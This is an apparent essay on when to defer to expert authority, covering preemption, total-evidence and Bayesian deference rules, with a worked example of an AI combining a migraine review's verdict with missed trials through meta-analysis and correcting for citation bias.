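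A believer in total evidence can reply that the AI made a different mistake. An AI that knew it misread one result in ten, and knew that the reviewers didn't, would follow them whenever its reading differed from theirs. It would still get 2.24 while using all its evidence. The reply is correct, but it requires the AI to know how often it misreads, and bad readers often judge this poorly. Lackey, who opposes preemption, fairly describes the worry using the example of someone who is poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If that person weighs the colleague's word against their own impressions, the weighing may be as sexist as the impressions.

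### Weighing the expert's word

Lackey sees experts as advisers, and her model is the expert witness. Each side in a trial calls its own experts, and nobody tells the jurors that an expert's word is final. If it were, the jurors would have little to do.

An adviser also owes you the reasons for a conclusion. In one of Lackey's cases, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a competent colleague who had time to tell her the diagnosis but nothing about the scans. Lackey grants that Matilda may know the diagnosis is true, but thinks she shouldn't assert it flatly as an expert because she couldn't answer any questions about it. An AI that has seen only a review's conclusion is in much the same position when a user asks why the supplement doesn't work.

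Lackey thinks her account also helps when experts disagree. Even if you can't tell which of two experts is right, you can tell which one explains the issue more clearly and handles your questions better. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends the authority view against her criticisms and argues that the adviser view lacks the advantages she claims for it. The criticism seems justified on this point. Someone selling the supplement may explain it more clearly and listen more patiently than a review team does, but that doesn't make the supplement work. Lackey does require advisers to be reliable, but laypeople have trouble judging reliability.

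Lackey also argues that preemption leaves you stuck when two authorities conflict, since each verdict is supposed to replace your own reasons and you can't weigh one replacement against another. A preemptionist can answer that you should suspend judgement, because each verdict undermines your grounds for accepting the other. If two careful reviews disagreed about the same trials, an AI following Lackey could use its own reading of the trials to help decide between them, while an AI following preemption would report that the question is open.

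Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, offers a formula for weighing an expert's opinion against your own. In his example, Maria is an expert with a credence of 0.8 in some claim. You have the same evidence and would put it at 0.9. If her opinion should count twice as much as yours, your final credence is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.83. If it should count only 10% more, your final credence is about 0.85. Dougherty compares this to working out a student's final grade from marks of different weights.

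Dougherty's main complaint is that preemption treats authority as all or nothing when expertise comes in degrees. Zagzebski accepts that a small advantage doesn't make someone an authority for you. So as a source's advantage grows, your own reasoning must at some point go from counting to not counting at all, which he finds strange. He can think of only two situations in which setting your reasoning aside makes sense. One is being certain that you have no idea what you're doing, and he doubts that anyone should ever be certain of that. The other is when you haven't started thinking about the question and the expert is so far ahead that doing so would waste your time. Good's theorem allows for practical reasons like this, because it assumes that considering the evidence uses no time or other resources.

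Dougherty also argues from simplicity. Everyone already accepts that experts are good sources of evidence, and if this explains why it is reasonable to believe them, we don't need a special reason that replaces others. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, maintains that trust in another person is a first-person reason, which can't be added to ordinary evidence. Dougherty finds this hard to believe. If he sees grocery bags on the floor and Jill then tells him that Jim has been to the market, he becomes more confident that Jim went, even though seeing the bags and hearing it from Jill are very different kinds of reason.

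Dougherty has the better case in that exchange, but Grundmann's version of preemption largely avoids both of Dougherty's arguments. It relies only on undercutting defeat, which is not mysterious, and it allows for partial defeat, so your own reasoning can lose its weight gradually. The remaining question is whether 0.83 is a sensible answer in Maria's case. If she has weighed exactly the evidence you have, and weighs it better, your 0.9 seems to add only your mistakes.

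### When you and the authority already agree

The examples so far involve disagreement, but Jäger argued that preemption looks worse when the expert agrees with you. Croce's *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities* adapts a case from him in which you see a bird in a tree and think, without being sure, that it is a red cardinal. A passing ornithologist confirms it. Under preemption, you should now believe this only because the ornithologist does. Jäger doubts that people can set aside what they saw, and sees no reason why they should, since it has just turned out to be accurate.

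Zagzebski replies that the ornithologist has already noticed everything you can see about the bird, so adding your glimpse to the expert's judgement doesn't give you better grounds for belief. People may find it psychologically hard to set their own reasons aside, but she is describing what is rational.

Croce then changes the case so that you have lost your glasses but recognise a red cardinal's song. Your sister doesn't know the song, but she can see the bird clearly and tells you that it is a red cardinal. She is better placed than you are, yet you have evidence that played no part in her judgement, and Croce concludes that it would be irrational to drop it. This refutes Zagzebski's unqualified rule but not Grundmann's, which exempts any evidence you have reason to think the authority lacked.

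Dormandy builds a general argument against preemption from the agreement problem. Philosophers distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and basing the belief on them. If you have two good reasons for a belief but base it on only one, it has less support than it could have. Preemption requires this whenever your own reasons agree with the authority's verdict, so, she argues, it leaves your belief less justified than it could be. Jäger reports that she also uses this argument to answer the charge of double counting.

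Dormandy's other argument is that your own reasons make a belief more stable, much as a larger sample makes a poll's estimate more stable. If half of the 100 voters you have polled plan to vote "remain", ten more interviews with "leave" voters will lower your estimate to 45%, but they would hardly change it if you had polled 100,000. Similarly, suppose you have read about gentians before a mountain walk, where a botanist identifies some purple flowers as gentians. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, your reading still supports the belief.

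Dormandy proposes the "proper-basing view". When you believe something on authority, you base the belief on the authority's word and on any reasons of your own that support it. You still have your reasons against it, but they no longer carry any weight. In her view, the authority's verdict undercuts them, just as the red lights undercut the widgets' look as evidence of their color. This is because the authority has presumably considered those reasons and rejected them.

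This treats favourable and unfavourable reasons unequally, and preemptionists can object that it leads to overconfidence. Suppose reviewers are 70% confident that a treatment works. Two of the trials they reviewed have likelihood ratios of 2 and 1/2, so they cancel out. An AI that has read both but counts only the one that agrees with the verdict raises its credence to 82%, and so moves away from the better judge for no good reason.

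Her claim that your own reasons add support is much stronger when the AI knows only that the reviewers think the treatment works, not how confident they are. If the AI then reads one of their trials and finds it strong, it learns something new, because this suggests that the reviewers had a strong case rather than a marginal one. But reviewers usually grade their certainty, however roughly, and the more precise the grade, the less the AI can learn by reading the trial. The point about stability holds in either case, but an AI can address it by keeping a record of its own reading, which preemption permits.

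### Authorities who help you understand

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian" approach to authority and proposes a "Socratic" alternative. A Socratic authority helps you see how your reasons fit together, which of them are good, and where you went wrong. Plato's Socrates did this while claiming not to know the answer himself. Jäger observes that good teachers rarely want pupils to drop their own reasons and adopt the teacher's view.

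In the migraine case, a reviewer might explain that one encouraging trial lost a third of its participants, mostly people whose headaches had not improved. An AI that learns this can see for itself why the trial shows so little, so it no longer has a favourable reading to set aside. It will also notice the same fault in the next trial.

The preemptionist's best reply is that the two accounts serve different goals. An AI can adopt the reviewers' verdict today while also studying their reasons, and the verdict remains the best guide until that study has made the AI a better judge. Croce similarly distinguishes authorities of belief from authorities of understanding. This reply seems right, but Jäger still has a point, because telling a user that reviewers doubt the supplement doesn't help if the user asked why they doubt it.

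Jäger also reports the philosopher Sarah Wright's argument that preemption would encourage closed-mindedness in authorities. If the fact that an authority believes something replaces all other reasons, the authority could apparently ignore whatever anyone else brings up. A review team that reasoned this way would discard a message about two trials it had missed. But preemption is a rule for people who defer to someone better placed, and, as Jäger notes, nobody is an authority over themselves, so the reviewers can't use it to dismiss the message.

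### How far apart the two camps are

Preemptionists who accept Grundmann's conditions and believers in total evidence give an AI much the same instructions in many cases.

| What the AI has | Total-evidence view | Preemption with Grundmann's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A trial the reviewers never saw | Use it | Use it |
| A reason from outside the reviewers' field | Use it | Use it |
| Its own reading of trials they weighed, when they are clearly far better judges | Give it very little weight | Give it none |
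| Its own reading of those trials, when their advantage is small or uncertain | Give it real weight | Give it reduced weight |

The practical disagreement is about re-weighing shared evidence, and its size can be calculated. The migraine reviewers' verdict leaves a credence of 0.2 that the supplement works. Suppose the AI's own reading of the same eight trials would put it at 0.3. A preemptionist AI stays at 0.2. Under Dougherty's formula, an AI moves to 0.21 if it gives the reviewers' opinion nine times the weight of its own, and to 0.23 if it gives their opinion twice the weight.

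Adding the two trials that the reviewers missed, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raises the three credences to 0.69, 0.71 and 0.73. The choice between the philosophical views changes the result by at most four percentage points, while the new trials change it by about fifty. For an AI in this position, checking whether those trials are sound therefore matters far more than settling the debate about preemption.

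The debate matters more when the two readings of the shared trials are far apart. If the AI's reading gave 0.8 and the reviewers' gave 0.2, Dougherty's formula would put the AI at 0.26 or 0.4, depending on the weights, and preemption would keep it at 0.2. But with a gap that wide, one side has probably made a mistake that someone could find, and the AI will learn more by rechecking the trials for it than by choosing a weight.

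## What probability theory says about deferring to a better source

Dougherty's formula averages your credence with an expert's, but it gives no way to work out how much weight the expert's credence deserves. Bayesian philosophers instead treat the expert's credence as a fact you can learn, much like a thermometer reading, and ask how confident you should then be in the claim.

### Copying the expert's number

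The simplest answer is to copy it. If P(H | B) stands for your credence in H given B, the rule is:

P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) gives the example of deferring to a weather forecaster. His probability for rain, given that she puts it at 60%, is also 60%. Philosophers have proposed similar rules for deferring to things other than people. Gallow cites David Lewis's principle that your credence in something should match its objective chance, unless you have evidence of an extraordinary kind. *Deference Done Right* also counts your future credences among the experts you might defer to.

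Bayes' rule explains why copying someone else's credence can be right. In the earlier treatment example, a positive study raised your credence from 0.4 to 0.73, and a negative one lowered it to 0.14. Suppose you haven't read the study, but a colleague who otherwise agrees with you about everything has. If you learn that her credence is 0.73, you can infer that the study was positive, so by Bayes' rule your credence should be 0.73 too.

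Now suppose you have also read a second, independent study with a likelihood ratio of 3, which she hasn't seen. Multiplying her odds of 8 to 3 by 3 gives 8 to 1, so your credence should be 0.89. Copying her 0.73 would ignore your study. In Elga's version, a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but someone who hears the forecast has been secretly seeding the clouds and would be foolish to settle on 5%.

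The rule also fails for some values of x. Elga would believe a forecaster who was confident of snow, but he would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. He thinks copying an expert whatever she says is reasonable only in highly idealised cases.

### More information or better judgement

Someone who copies the forecaster's number trusts both her information and her judgement. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished the two in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). A database expert has more information than you, while an analyst expert is better at judging what a given piece of information supports. A drunk forecaster with a full set of satellite data has the information but lacks the judgement.

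If an AI has read trials that the reviewers missed, it can't treat them as a database expert who knows everything it knows. (They may still know things it doesn't, such as unpublished results that a trial team sent them.) But it can treat them as an analyst. Write Q for the expert's credences and E for the evidence that you have and the expert lacks. The rule for an analyst is then:

P(H | the expert's credences are Q) = Q(H | E)

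In words, your credence should be the one the expert would have after also learning E. Elga calls a source you treat this way a guru. A guru can know much less than you do. In one of Elga's examples, Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it a year from now. He shouldn't copy his future self's doubts about the sushi, but he can rely on what that future self would think with today's memories, which is that he had sushi.

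An AI that knows of a missed trial should therefore ask what the reviewers would conclude if someone showed it to them. In odds form:

reviewers' odds after seeing the trial = reviewers' likelihood ratio for the trial × reviewers' odds before

The AI takes both numbers on the right from the reviewers, including their opinion of how much the new trial is worth. Its own likelihood ratio matters only as an estimate of theirs. In the migraine case, the reviewers' odds were 1 to 4, and the AI thought each of the two missed trials had a ratio of 3, so its credence was 0.69. If it expects that the reviewers, as stricter judges, would give each trial only 1.5, its credence should be 0.36. It has some basis for this estimate, because the reviewers' published ratings of the other eight trials show what they penalised.

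Sofia Bokros doubts that people can often make this estimate. She imagines an amateur detective who finds a clue that seems to point to suspect B, while the chief inspector, whose files are secret, suspects A. Combined with what is in the files, the clue might strengthen the case against A. The detective's best move is to give the inspector the clue and defer to whatever she then concludes. Until then, Bokros thinks he may do best to keep deferring to the inspector's current verdict, because using the clue well would require him to judge it as competently as the inspector would.

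That requirement seems too strict to me. Suppose the AI finds one missed trial and can't tell whether the reviewers would give it a ratio of 3 or dismiss it with a ratio of 1. Their credence would be either 0.43 or 0.20. If the AI thinks these equally likely, its own credence should be their average, about 0.31. Uncertainty about the reviewers' reaction reduces the trial's effect, but it justifies ignoring the trial only if their possible credences average out to their current one.

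### When the reviewers may already have counted the study

The analyst rule applies to evidence that the expert lacks, and an AI may not know whether a study falls into that category. Take the earlier case of reviewers who are 70% confident that a treatment works and a study with a likelihood ratio of 2. The AI's credence should be about 82% if the study is new and independent of theirs, and 70% if they have already counted it. An AI that gives even odds to the two possibilities should take the average:

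0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 70% = 76%

More generally, the AI's credence should be 70% plus about 12 percentage points times the probability that the study is new. A probability of 0.1 gives about 71%, and 0.9 gives about 81%. The AI must assess this probability after reading both the verdict and the study, since their contents can be clues to whether the study is new. For instance, if a summary of the review mentions an unusually large trial in Denmark and the study fits that description, the study is less likely to be new.

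Averaging the likelihood ratios instead, and so multiplying the reviewers' odds by 1.5, gives a slightly wrong answer of 78%. The bigger risk is failing to check whether the review already included the study when the study is strong. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the AI's credence should be 96% if the study is new and 70% if it isn't, and the average of 83% is far from both. The AI could usually find out which is right by reading the review's list of included studies.

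### Agents who don't have all the credences they need

A thoroughly Bayesian AI would treat the review's verdict like any other data. It would estimate how probable it was that these reviewers would report exactly 70% if the treatment worked and if it didn't, then apply Bayes' rule. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, argues that this is too demanding for real agents, who would need credences about every report that every expert might make, including reports on things they have never thought about. One of his examples is a Londoner whose weather app suddenly shows a 30% chance of a hurricane. He also finds it odd that the Londoner's answer should depend on their own uninformed guess about hurricanes when they have just heard from an expert.

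Roussos's alternative borrows an idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Someone who looks at a cloth by candlelight might become 70% confident that it is green without learning any fact for certain. Jeffrey took this new credence as given and worked out how the person's other credences should change. Roussos treats an expert's report the same way. The report directly sets your credence in the claim, and you then adjust the credences that depend on it.

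Suppose a review fixes the AI's credence that the supplement works at 0.2. The AI thinks the user has a 60% chance of fewer attacks next month if the supplement works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Its credence that the user will have fewer attacks should then be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.36.

The method also covers reports that the simple rule leaves out. In another of Roussos's examples, Eva has a 4% lifetime risk of ovarian cancer because of her family history, and a doctor tells her that the risk is 23% for people with a certain mutation. Only one person in a thousand has the mutation, and Eva hasn't had her test result yet. She should change her credence that she will get cancer if she has the mutation, but not her credence that she has the mutation. Her estimate of her overall risk then stays close to 4%.

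Roussos admits that his method can't handle experts who contradict each other, because the last report heard overwrites the others. The same problem arises when a review has missed a trial. An AI that reads the review and then a trial with a likelihood ratio of 3 goes from 0.2 to 0.43. If it reads the same trial first, the review overwrites what it learned and it ends at 0.2. Roussos assumes an ideal expert, so this is more a limit on where his method applies than a mistake in it. An AI could avoid the problem by setting its credence to what the reviewers would say given the trial, which is the analyst rule again.

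### Experts who doubt themselves

The copying rule also fails whenever the expert might be unsure of being the expert (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, *Deference Done Better*, 2021).

Suppose two teams, North and South, have reviewed the same migraine trials. You want to follow the better judge, but you have no idea which team that is. North is 90% confident that it is better, and South is 80% confident that South is. Under the copying rule, you must adopt all of North's credences given that North is better, including its 90% confidence that it is better. But given that North is better, you should be 100% confident that it is. So you can't follow the copying rule for every claim if the expert might doubt, even reasonably, that it is the better judge.

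A popular repair is to adopt the credences the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Like the analyst rule, this adds something you are supposing to what the expert already knows. Dorst and colleagues accept that deference requires following the repaired rule, but show that this isn't enough, because you can satisfy the rule while knowing that the expert is wrong. If each team in the example is only 20% confident that it is the better one, the repaired rule still works, because the better team would become certain if it learned the truth. But if offered an even bet on which team is better, the better team will bet on the other one and lose.

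Their own account starts from decisions. You defer to an expert if, whatever decision you faced, you would rather use the expert's credences than your own. In the original example, you would hand over a bet on which team is better, because whichever team is better is more confident of the truth than you are at 50%. In the changed example, you would make the bet yourself.

This preference turns out to be equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t:

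your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

So if you learn that the reviewers expect the supplement to prevent at least one attack a month, you should expect at least one too. The same holds for "at most". Self-doubt causes less trouble here, because an expert who learned that they were the expert would plausibly move their estimate further in the direction it already leans, so it would stay above the threshold. The condition has to cover quantities as well as claims. Dorst had earlier proposed a version for claims alone, but the paper gives a case with three possibilities in which someone satisfies that version and should still refuse to let the expert decide.

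### A better forecaster whose number needs adjusting

Total trust in this form covers every question, and few sources deserve that. Dorst and colleagues found that when an expert has no self-doubt, totally trusting them on everything is equivalent to copying them, but totally trusting them on only some questions is not.

In an example from Levinstein, a forecaster called Alice always puts the chance of rain at 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Before hearing from her, your credence in rain is 40%. She is clearly the better forecaster but a little overconfident, so when she says 75%, your best estimate is 70%. When you learn only that she said at least 75%, your estimate is 75%.

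These figures fit together if it always rains when she says 100%, and she says 75% five times as often as she says 100%. Imagine a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, so that it is worth taking only if rain is more than 72% likely. Over the days when Alice says at least 75%, the options compare as follows:

| Who decides | When they bet | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| You, without hearing Alice | Never | $0 |
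| Alice | At 75% and at 100% | $3.00 |
| You, after hearing Alice | Only at 100% | $4.67 |

Levinstein argues that, whatever the stakes, you would rather let Alice decide than decide without her. But you do even better if you listen to her, adjust your own estimate, and use that to decide.

An AI that has read a review is like someone who has already heard from Alice. It may be right to prefer the reviewers' credence to the one it would have had without them, but that alone doesn't justify adopting their credence unchanged. If it knows that verdicts of this kind tend to be slightly too confident, it should be slightly less confident than the reviewers.

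### Does copying maximise accuracy?

*Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, an earlier paper by Levinstein, shows that you trust an expert about a question, in the sense of preferring to let them decide, if and only if you expect them to be more accurate about it than you are. Bokros goes further and argues that if a source is more accurate than you, copying its credence maximises your expected accuracy.

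She measures accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose that 80% of the claims in which reviewers have a credence of 0.8 are true. An AI that copies their credence has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. If it lowers its credence to 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.17. If it suspends judgement, which Bokros treats as a credence of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25. So Keren's proposal to suspend judgement when you and the expert disagree, which worked against Raz's version of the argument, looks much worse once the AI can report degrees of confidence.

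Bokros assumes that only accuracy matters, not understanding, and that each body of evidence supports exactly one credence. She also assumes at first that you are certain the source is more accurate than you on the claim in question. If you aren't certain, she recommends a weighted average that weights the source's credence by your probability that it is the better judge. This probability is the weight missing from Dougherty's formula. If an AI is 95% sure the reviewers judge better, and its own credence is 0.3 while theirs is 0.2, the weighted average is 0.205.

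You can also lose your certainty because of what the source says. When a verdict seems absurd, Bokros tentatively suggests that you stop trusting the source if, beforehand, the verdict was less likely to be right than you were to have misjudged the source. This test ignores how likely a bad source would be to give that verdict. Suppose a verdict had a 1% chance of being right and the reviewers had a 2% chance of being incompetent. By her test, the AI should stop trusting them. But if incompetent reviewers would reach this verdict only one time in ten, and competent ones would reach it exactly when it was right, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the verdict is right.

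Her main argument, in reply to Keren and Lackey, is that to beat an expert you would need to spot the expert's mistakes reliably, and that if you could, the expert would no longer be your superior on those claims. The argument has a further gap, because an AI can improve on the reviewers' credences without ever being able to say that they are wrong.

In the earlier example, reviewers got 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Suppose the AI's mistakes were independent of theirs, and the reviewers were right on 88% of the questions where the AI's own answer matched theirs and 68% of those where it didn't. The AI should still side with the reviewers every time, but with a credence of 0.88 when its own answer matches theirs and 0.68 when it doesn't. This lowers its expected penalty from 0.16 to about 0.15. Bokros acknowledges in a footnote that a layperson's agreement can sometimes reassure experts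 that they haven't slipped up, but she treats such cases as exceptions.

### When your own reading adds nothing

The value of the AI's own answer depends on how its mistakes relate to the reviewers'. In each row below, the reviewers are right 80% of the time and the AI 65%.

| The AI's mistakes | Agrees when reviewers are right | Agrees when reviewers are wrong | Credence in the verdict if it agrees | Credence in the verdict if it disagrees |
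|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the reviewers' | 65% | 35% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Random slips in copying their judgement | 75% | 75% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All of theirs, plus some of its own | 81% | 100% | 0.76 | 1.00 |

When the AI and the reviewers have read the same trials, preemption is correct only if the AI agrees with the reviewers equally often whether they are right or wrong. Its own reading then adds no information once it knows theirs. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, its reading deserves some weight, as Lackey and Dougherty would expect. If it makes every mistake the reviewers make and a few more, disagreeing with them should make it more confident in their verdict, which neither camp would expect. An average like Dougherty's can't produce that result, because it always moves the AI towards its own first opinion.

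So probability theory supports the total-evidence view as the general principle. You should respond to everything you know, including your own first impression and the expert's verdict. But this principle doesn't settle whether your impression deserves any weight, and neither does the fact that reviewers are better judges. Grundmann argues that a layperson who departs from the expert has probably made an error. In these terms, he is claiming that laypeople's readings are noisy copies, which may well be true of most patients reading trial reports.

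On unshared evidence, the analyst rule partly satisfies both the total-evidence view and preemption. The AI uses every trial it knows of, as the total-evidence requirement demands, but it leaves the weighing to the reviewers. Bokros points out that the rule doesn't use your own earlier opinion of the claim, so she thinks it fits the total-evidence view no better than it fits preemption. The rule is very close to Grundmann's version of preemption, which exempts evidence the authority lacked. Grundmann leaves open who should weigh the exempted evidence. Under the analyst rule, the better judge should weigh it, even if the AI has to estimate what that judge would say.

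We can't tell from the philosophy alone how a particular AI's mistakes relate to the reviewers'. An AI that learned to assess trials largely by reading published reviews may well have picked up the reviewers' habits, including their bad ones. If so, it would tend to agree with the reviewers even when they are wrong, and its agreement would only weakly confirm their verdict, however carefully it had read the trials.

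## Revising a review's conclusion when it missed studies

The migraine example has so far taken it for granted that the AI's two extra trials are real, that the reviewers never weighed them and that nobody has already counted their patients. Before the AI lets the trials change a verdict, it needs to:

1. confirm that each study exists and is absent from the review,
2. find out whether the reviewers overlooked it, searched too early to find it or deliberately excluded it,
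3. check that its patients aren't already in the review under another report,
4. judge how biased its result may be,
5. combine its result with the reviewers'.

Only the last step is arithmetic, and it can't repair a mistake in the others.

### Is the study really missing?

An AI that relies on memory may cite a trial that nobody ran. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten language models for references in four fields and looked them up in three databases. The share with no good match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, though a spot check suggested that about a tenth of the unmatched references were real. All ten models invented more references when asked for recent work than for classic work, which matters here because trials missing from a review are often recent.

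If the trial exists, the AI can look for it in the review's list of included studies. Comparing titles isn't enough, since researchers often publish several papers about one trial. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* tells reviewers to group all the reports of a study and count it once, so a paper can be missing from the list even though its patients are already in the average. The trial's registration number usually shows whether the review already includes it. If there isn't one, the AI can compare the clinics, recruitment dates and number of participants.

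*Heavy or light*, a review of whether muscle growth depends on how heavy the weights are, shows how easily this mistake could happen. Its updated search returned 2,213 results, and the reviewers read 20 papers in full. They rejected 19 for unsuitable designs and the last because its data were a subset of the data from a study they had already included. An AI that came across that last paper on its own might well have mistaken it for a missed study. If a later report covers the old patients plus new ones, the AI should replace the old figures with the new ones, not add them together.

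### Why the reviewers left it out

The AI should check the review's table of excluded studies unless the trial came out after the reviewers' search. Cochrane requires reviewers to include in this table any study that a reader might reasonably expect to find in the review, with at least one reason for leaving it out. Cochrane EPOC's *Which studies should be included in the “Characteristics of excluded studies” table?* suggests also listing studies that another review of the same question included.

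When reviewers deliberately exclude a study, they have judged that it deserves no weight. Suppose they excluded one of the two migraine trials because its investigators let patients choose between the supplement and the placebo. If the AI adds that trial back with a likelihood ratio of 3, it overrules the reviewers on trial design, which they are good at judging. The reviewers and the AI have both seen this trial, so the AI's opinion of it deserves only as much weight as its reading of the other eight.

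The reason a review excluded a study matters. If reviewers left out a trial of a supplement because its participants were teenagers and the review was about adults, they made no judgement about whether the supplement works in teenagers. For a 16-year-old user, that trial may be the best evidence there is, and using it doesn't contradict the reviewers.

Sometimes a trial is in neither a Cochrane review's list of included studies nor its list of excluded ones. This doesn't prove that the reviewers overlooked it, because Cochrane lets them report only a number for the records they rejected on title and abstract. The AI can read the trial's abstract to judge whether the reviewers more likely missed it or rejected it. Suppose the review covers a supplement for adults with migraine. If the abstract plainly describes a randomised trial of that supplement in those patients, the reviewers probably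 never saw it. If it mentions migraine only in passing, someone may have rejected it in a few seconds, perhaps wrongly.

*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used a system of AI agents to redo a human team's meta-analysis of whether messages written by language models persuade people better than messages written by humans. The system included eight studies, three of which were not among the human team's seven. Two were sound additions, since one had come out after the human team's search and the other was a preprint on ResearchGate, which that team hadn't searched. The third was a mistake, because it measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them, and the human team's lead author judged that it wasn't directly relevant.

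The system also missed two of the human team's studies. Its search didn't find one, and it couldn't get the PDF of the other. It estimated the advantage of AI-written messages at 0.143 standard deviations, while the human team estimated it at 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call these results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. But 0.20 is larger than either estimate, so that test would also count a small advantage and no advantage as the same answer.

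If the reviewers really did overlook a trial, they may have overlooked others. The AI can estimate how many by running its own search. Suppose it finds six of the reviewers' eight trials, plus two they missed. Its search then seems to find about three-quarters of the eligible trials, so the eight it found suggest a total of ten or eleven. This assumes that the two searches miss trials independently. But both are likely to miss obscure trials, so the true number is probably higher.

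### Combining the results

Likelihood ratios were enough to judge whether the supplement works, but reviewers usually estimate how well it works. Suppose they use the risk ratio, which here is the share of people on the supplement who had an attack in the last month of the trial, divided by the share on placebo. A ratio of 0.9 means the share was 10% lower on the supplement, and 1 means no difference. Reviewers average the logarithms of these ratios, because the logarithms for a halved risk and a doubled risk are equally far from zero.

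The usual method, inverse-variance pooling, weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to have thrown it off. Suppose the review's eight trials together give a log risk ratio of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.08, and the two missed trials together give −0.30 with a standard error of 0.12. The weights are then 1/0.08² = 156 and 1/0.12² = 69, so:

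pooled log risk ratio = (156 × −0.05 + 69 × −0.30) / (156 + 69) ≈ −0.127

standard error = 1/√(156 + 69) ≈ 0.067

This is a risk ratio of 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 1.004. The interval just includes 1, so a strict reader would still report no statistically significant effect. If the missed trials had come out at −0.32 instead of −0.30, the same reader would have concluded that the supplement works. A more sensible conclusion is that the best estimate has moved from 5% fewer people with attacks to 12% fewer, and that no effect is still possible.

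That calculation treats the missed trials as free of bias. The AI should rate them by the reviewers' own standards, in keeping with Hall's analyst rule, and allow for any faults it finds. For example, it can add a bias variance to the square of the trials' standard error. If the AI thinks design faults could easily have shifted the result by 0.2 in either direction, it would use a variance of 0.04. The trials' share of the weight then falls from 31% to 11%, and the pooled ratio is about 0.93.

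If the faults probably favoured the supplement, as poor blinding often does, the AI should also correct the estimate itself. Removing an expected bias of 0.1 would bring the pooled ratio to 0.94. These allowances are judgements, like the earlier likelihood ratio of 3.

The two sources' estimates also differ by 0.25, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The missed trials may have used a higher dose or enrolled people with worse migraines. A random-effects model allows for such differences by assuming that the true effect varies between trials, and estimates the average effect.

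| Evidence | Log risk ratio (standard error) | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review's eight trials | −0.05 (0.08) | 0.95 | 0.81 to 1.11 |
| The two missed trials | −0.30 (0.12) | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.94 |
| Both, pooled | −0.127 (0.067) | 0.88 | 0.77 to 1.004 |
| Both, with a bias variance of 0.04 for the missed trials | −0.076 (0.076) | 0.93 | 0.80 to 1.07 |
| Both, with random effects | −0.159 (0.124) | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.09 |

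The random-effects estimate lies closer to the missed trials because the extra variance makes the weights more equal, so the smaller source counts for more. Its interval is also much wider.

Two numbers are a very poor basis for estimating how much true effects vary, so under random effects the AI should pool the ten separate trials if it can. To do this, it needs the result of each trial, which reviews often print in a chart. Under the simpler model, adding the new trials to the reviewers' average gives the same answer as pooling all ten.

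### Remembering only the striking trials

These calculations all assume that a missed trial's results did not affect whether the AI came across it. Suppose instead that the review is missing ten eligible trials, each with a standard error of 0.17, and that the AI remembers only the two with the most favourable results. Even if all ten were well run and measured the same true effect, some will look better than others by chance, and the best two will overstate the benefit by about 0.22 on average. Selection alone could therefore explain most of the −0.30 in the example.

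The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) of the pooled log risk ratio in this case.

| What the AI pools | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 0.080 |
| The review and two missed trials picked at random | 0.067 |
| The review and the two most favourable missed trials | 0.090 |
| The review and all ten missed trials | 0.045 |

The AI that remembers the two best trials has more information than the reviewers, all of it accurate, but its estimate is worse. It is also overconfident, because the standard error it calculates, 0.067, is too small. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, since the AI updates as though the trials had reached it at random. An AI that knew how its memory had selected the trials could subtract the 0.22, but it is hard to see how it would know that.

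Language models probably remember studies selectively. Naser tested ten models, and the median citation count of the real papers each model cited ranged from 359 to 1,133. Studies with favourable results also get more citations. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* found that trials showing a benefit from tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, were cited more than three times as often as neutral trials and nearly ten times as often as negative ones. A model that remembers the most cited trials of such a drug will therefore mostly remember the favourable ones.

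Naser found that when at least three models cite the same paper, it exists 95.6% of the time. Requiring this agreement is a good way to filter out invented trials, but it probably makes the selection less representative, because papers that several models cite are likely to be famous.

Searching reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which covered four cardiology topics, the articles ChatGPT-5 returned had a median of 130 citations, compared with 31 for those from PubMed, the standard medical database.

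An agent's early finds can also steer the rest of its search. If it reads a favourable trial first, it may search for similar ones and stop before it reaches the unfavourable ones. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this on 200 review questions by giving agents the same studies in different orders. They scored each study from −1 to 1 by the direction of its findings. The average score of the studies an agent read differed by 0.24 depending on whether the supporting or the opposing studies came first.

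The correction predicts a score for every study, including those the agent never opened. It then adjusts the average by how wrong the predictions were for the studies the agent did open. In this adjustment, a study the agent had a one in ten chance of opening counts ten times as much as one it was certain to open. The correction reduced the effect of the order from 0.24 to 0.15 and made the estimates 9% more accurate. But it works only if the agent records how likely it was to open each study, and nobody has such a record for what a model learned in training.

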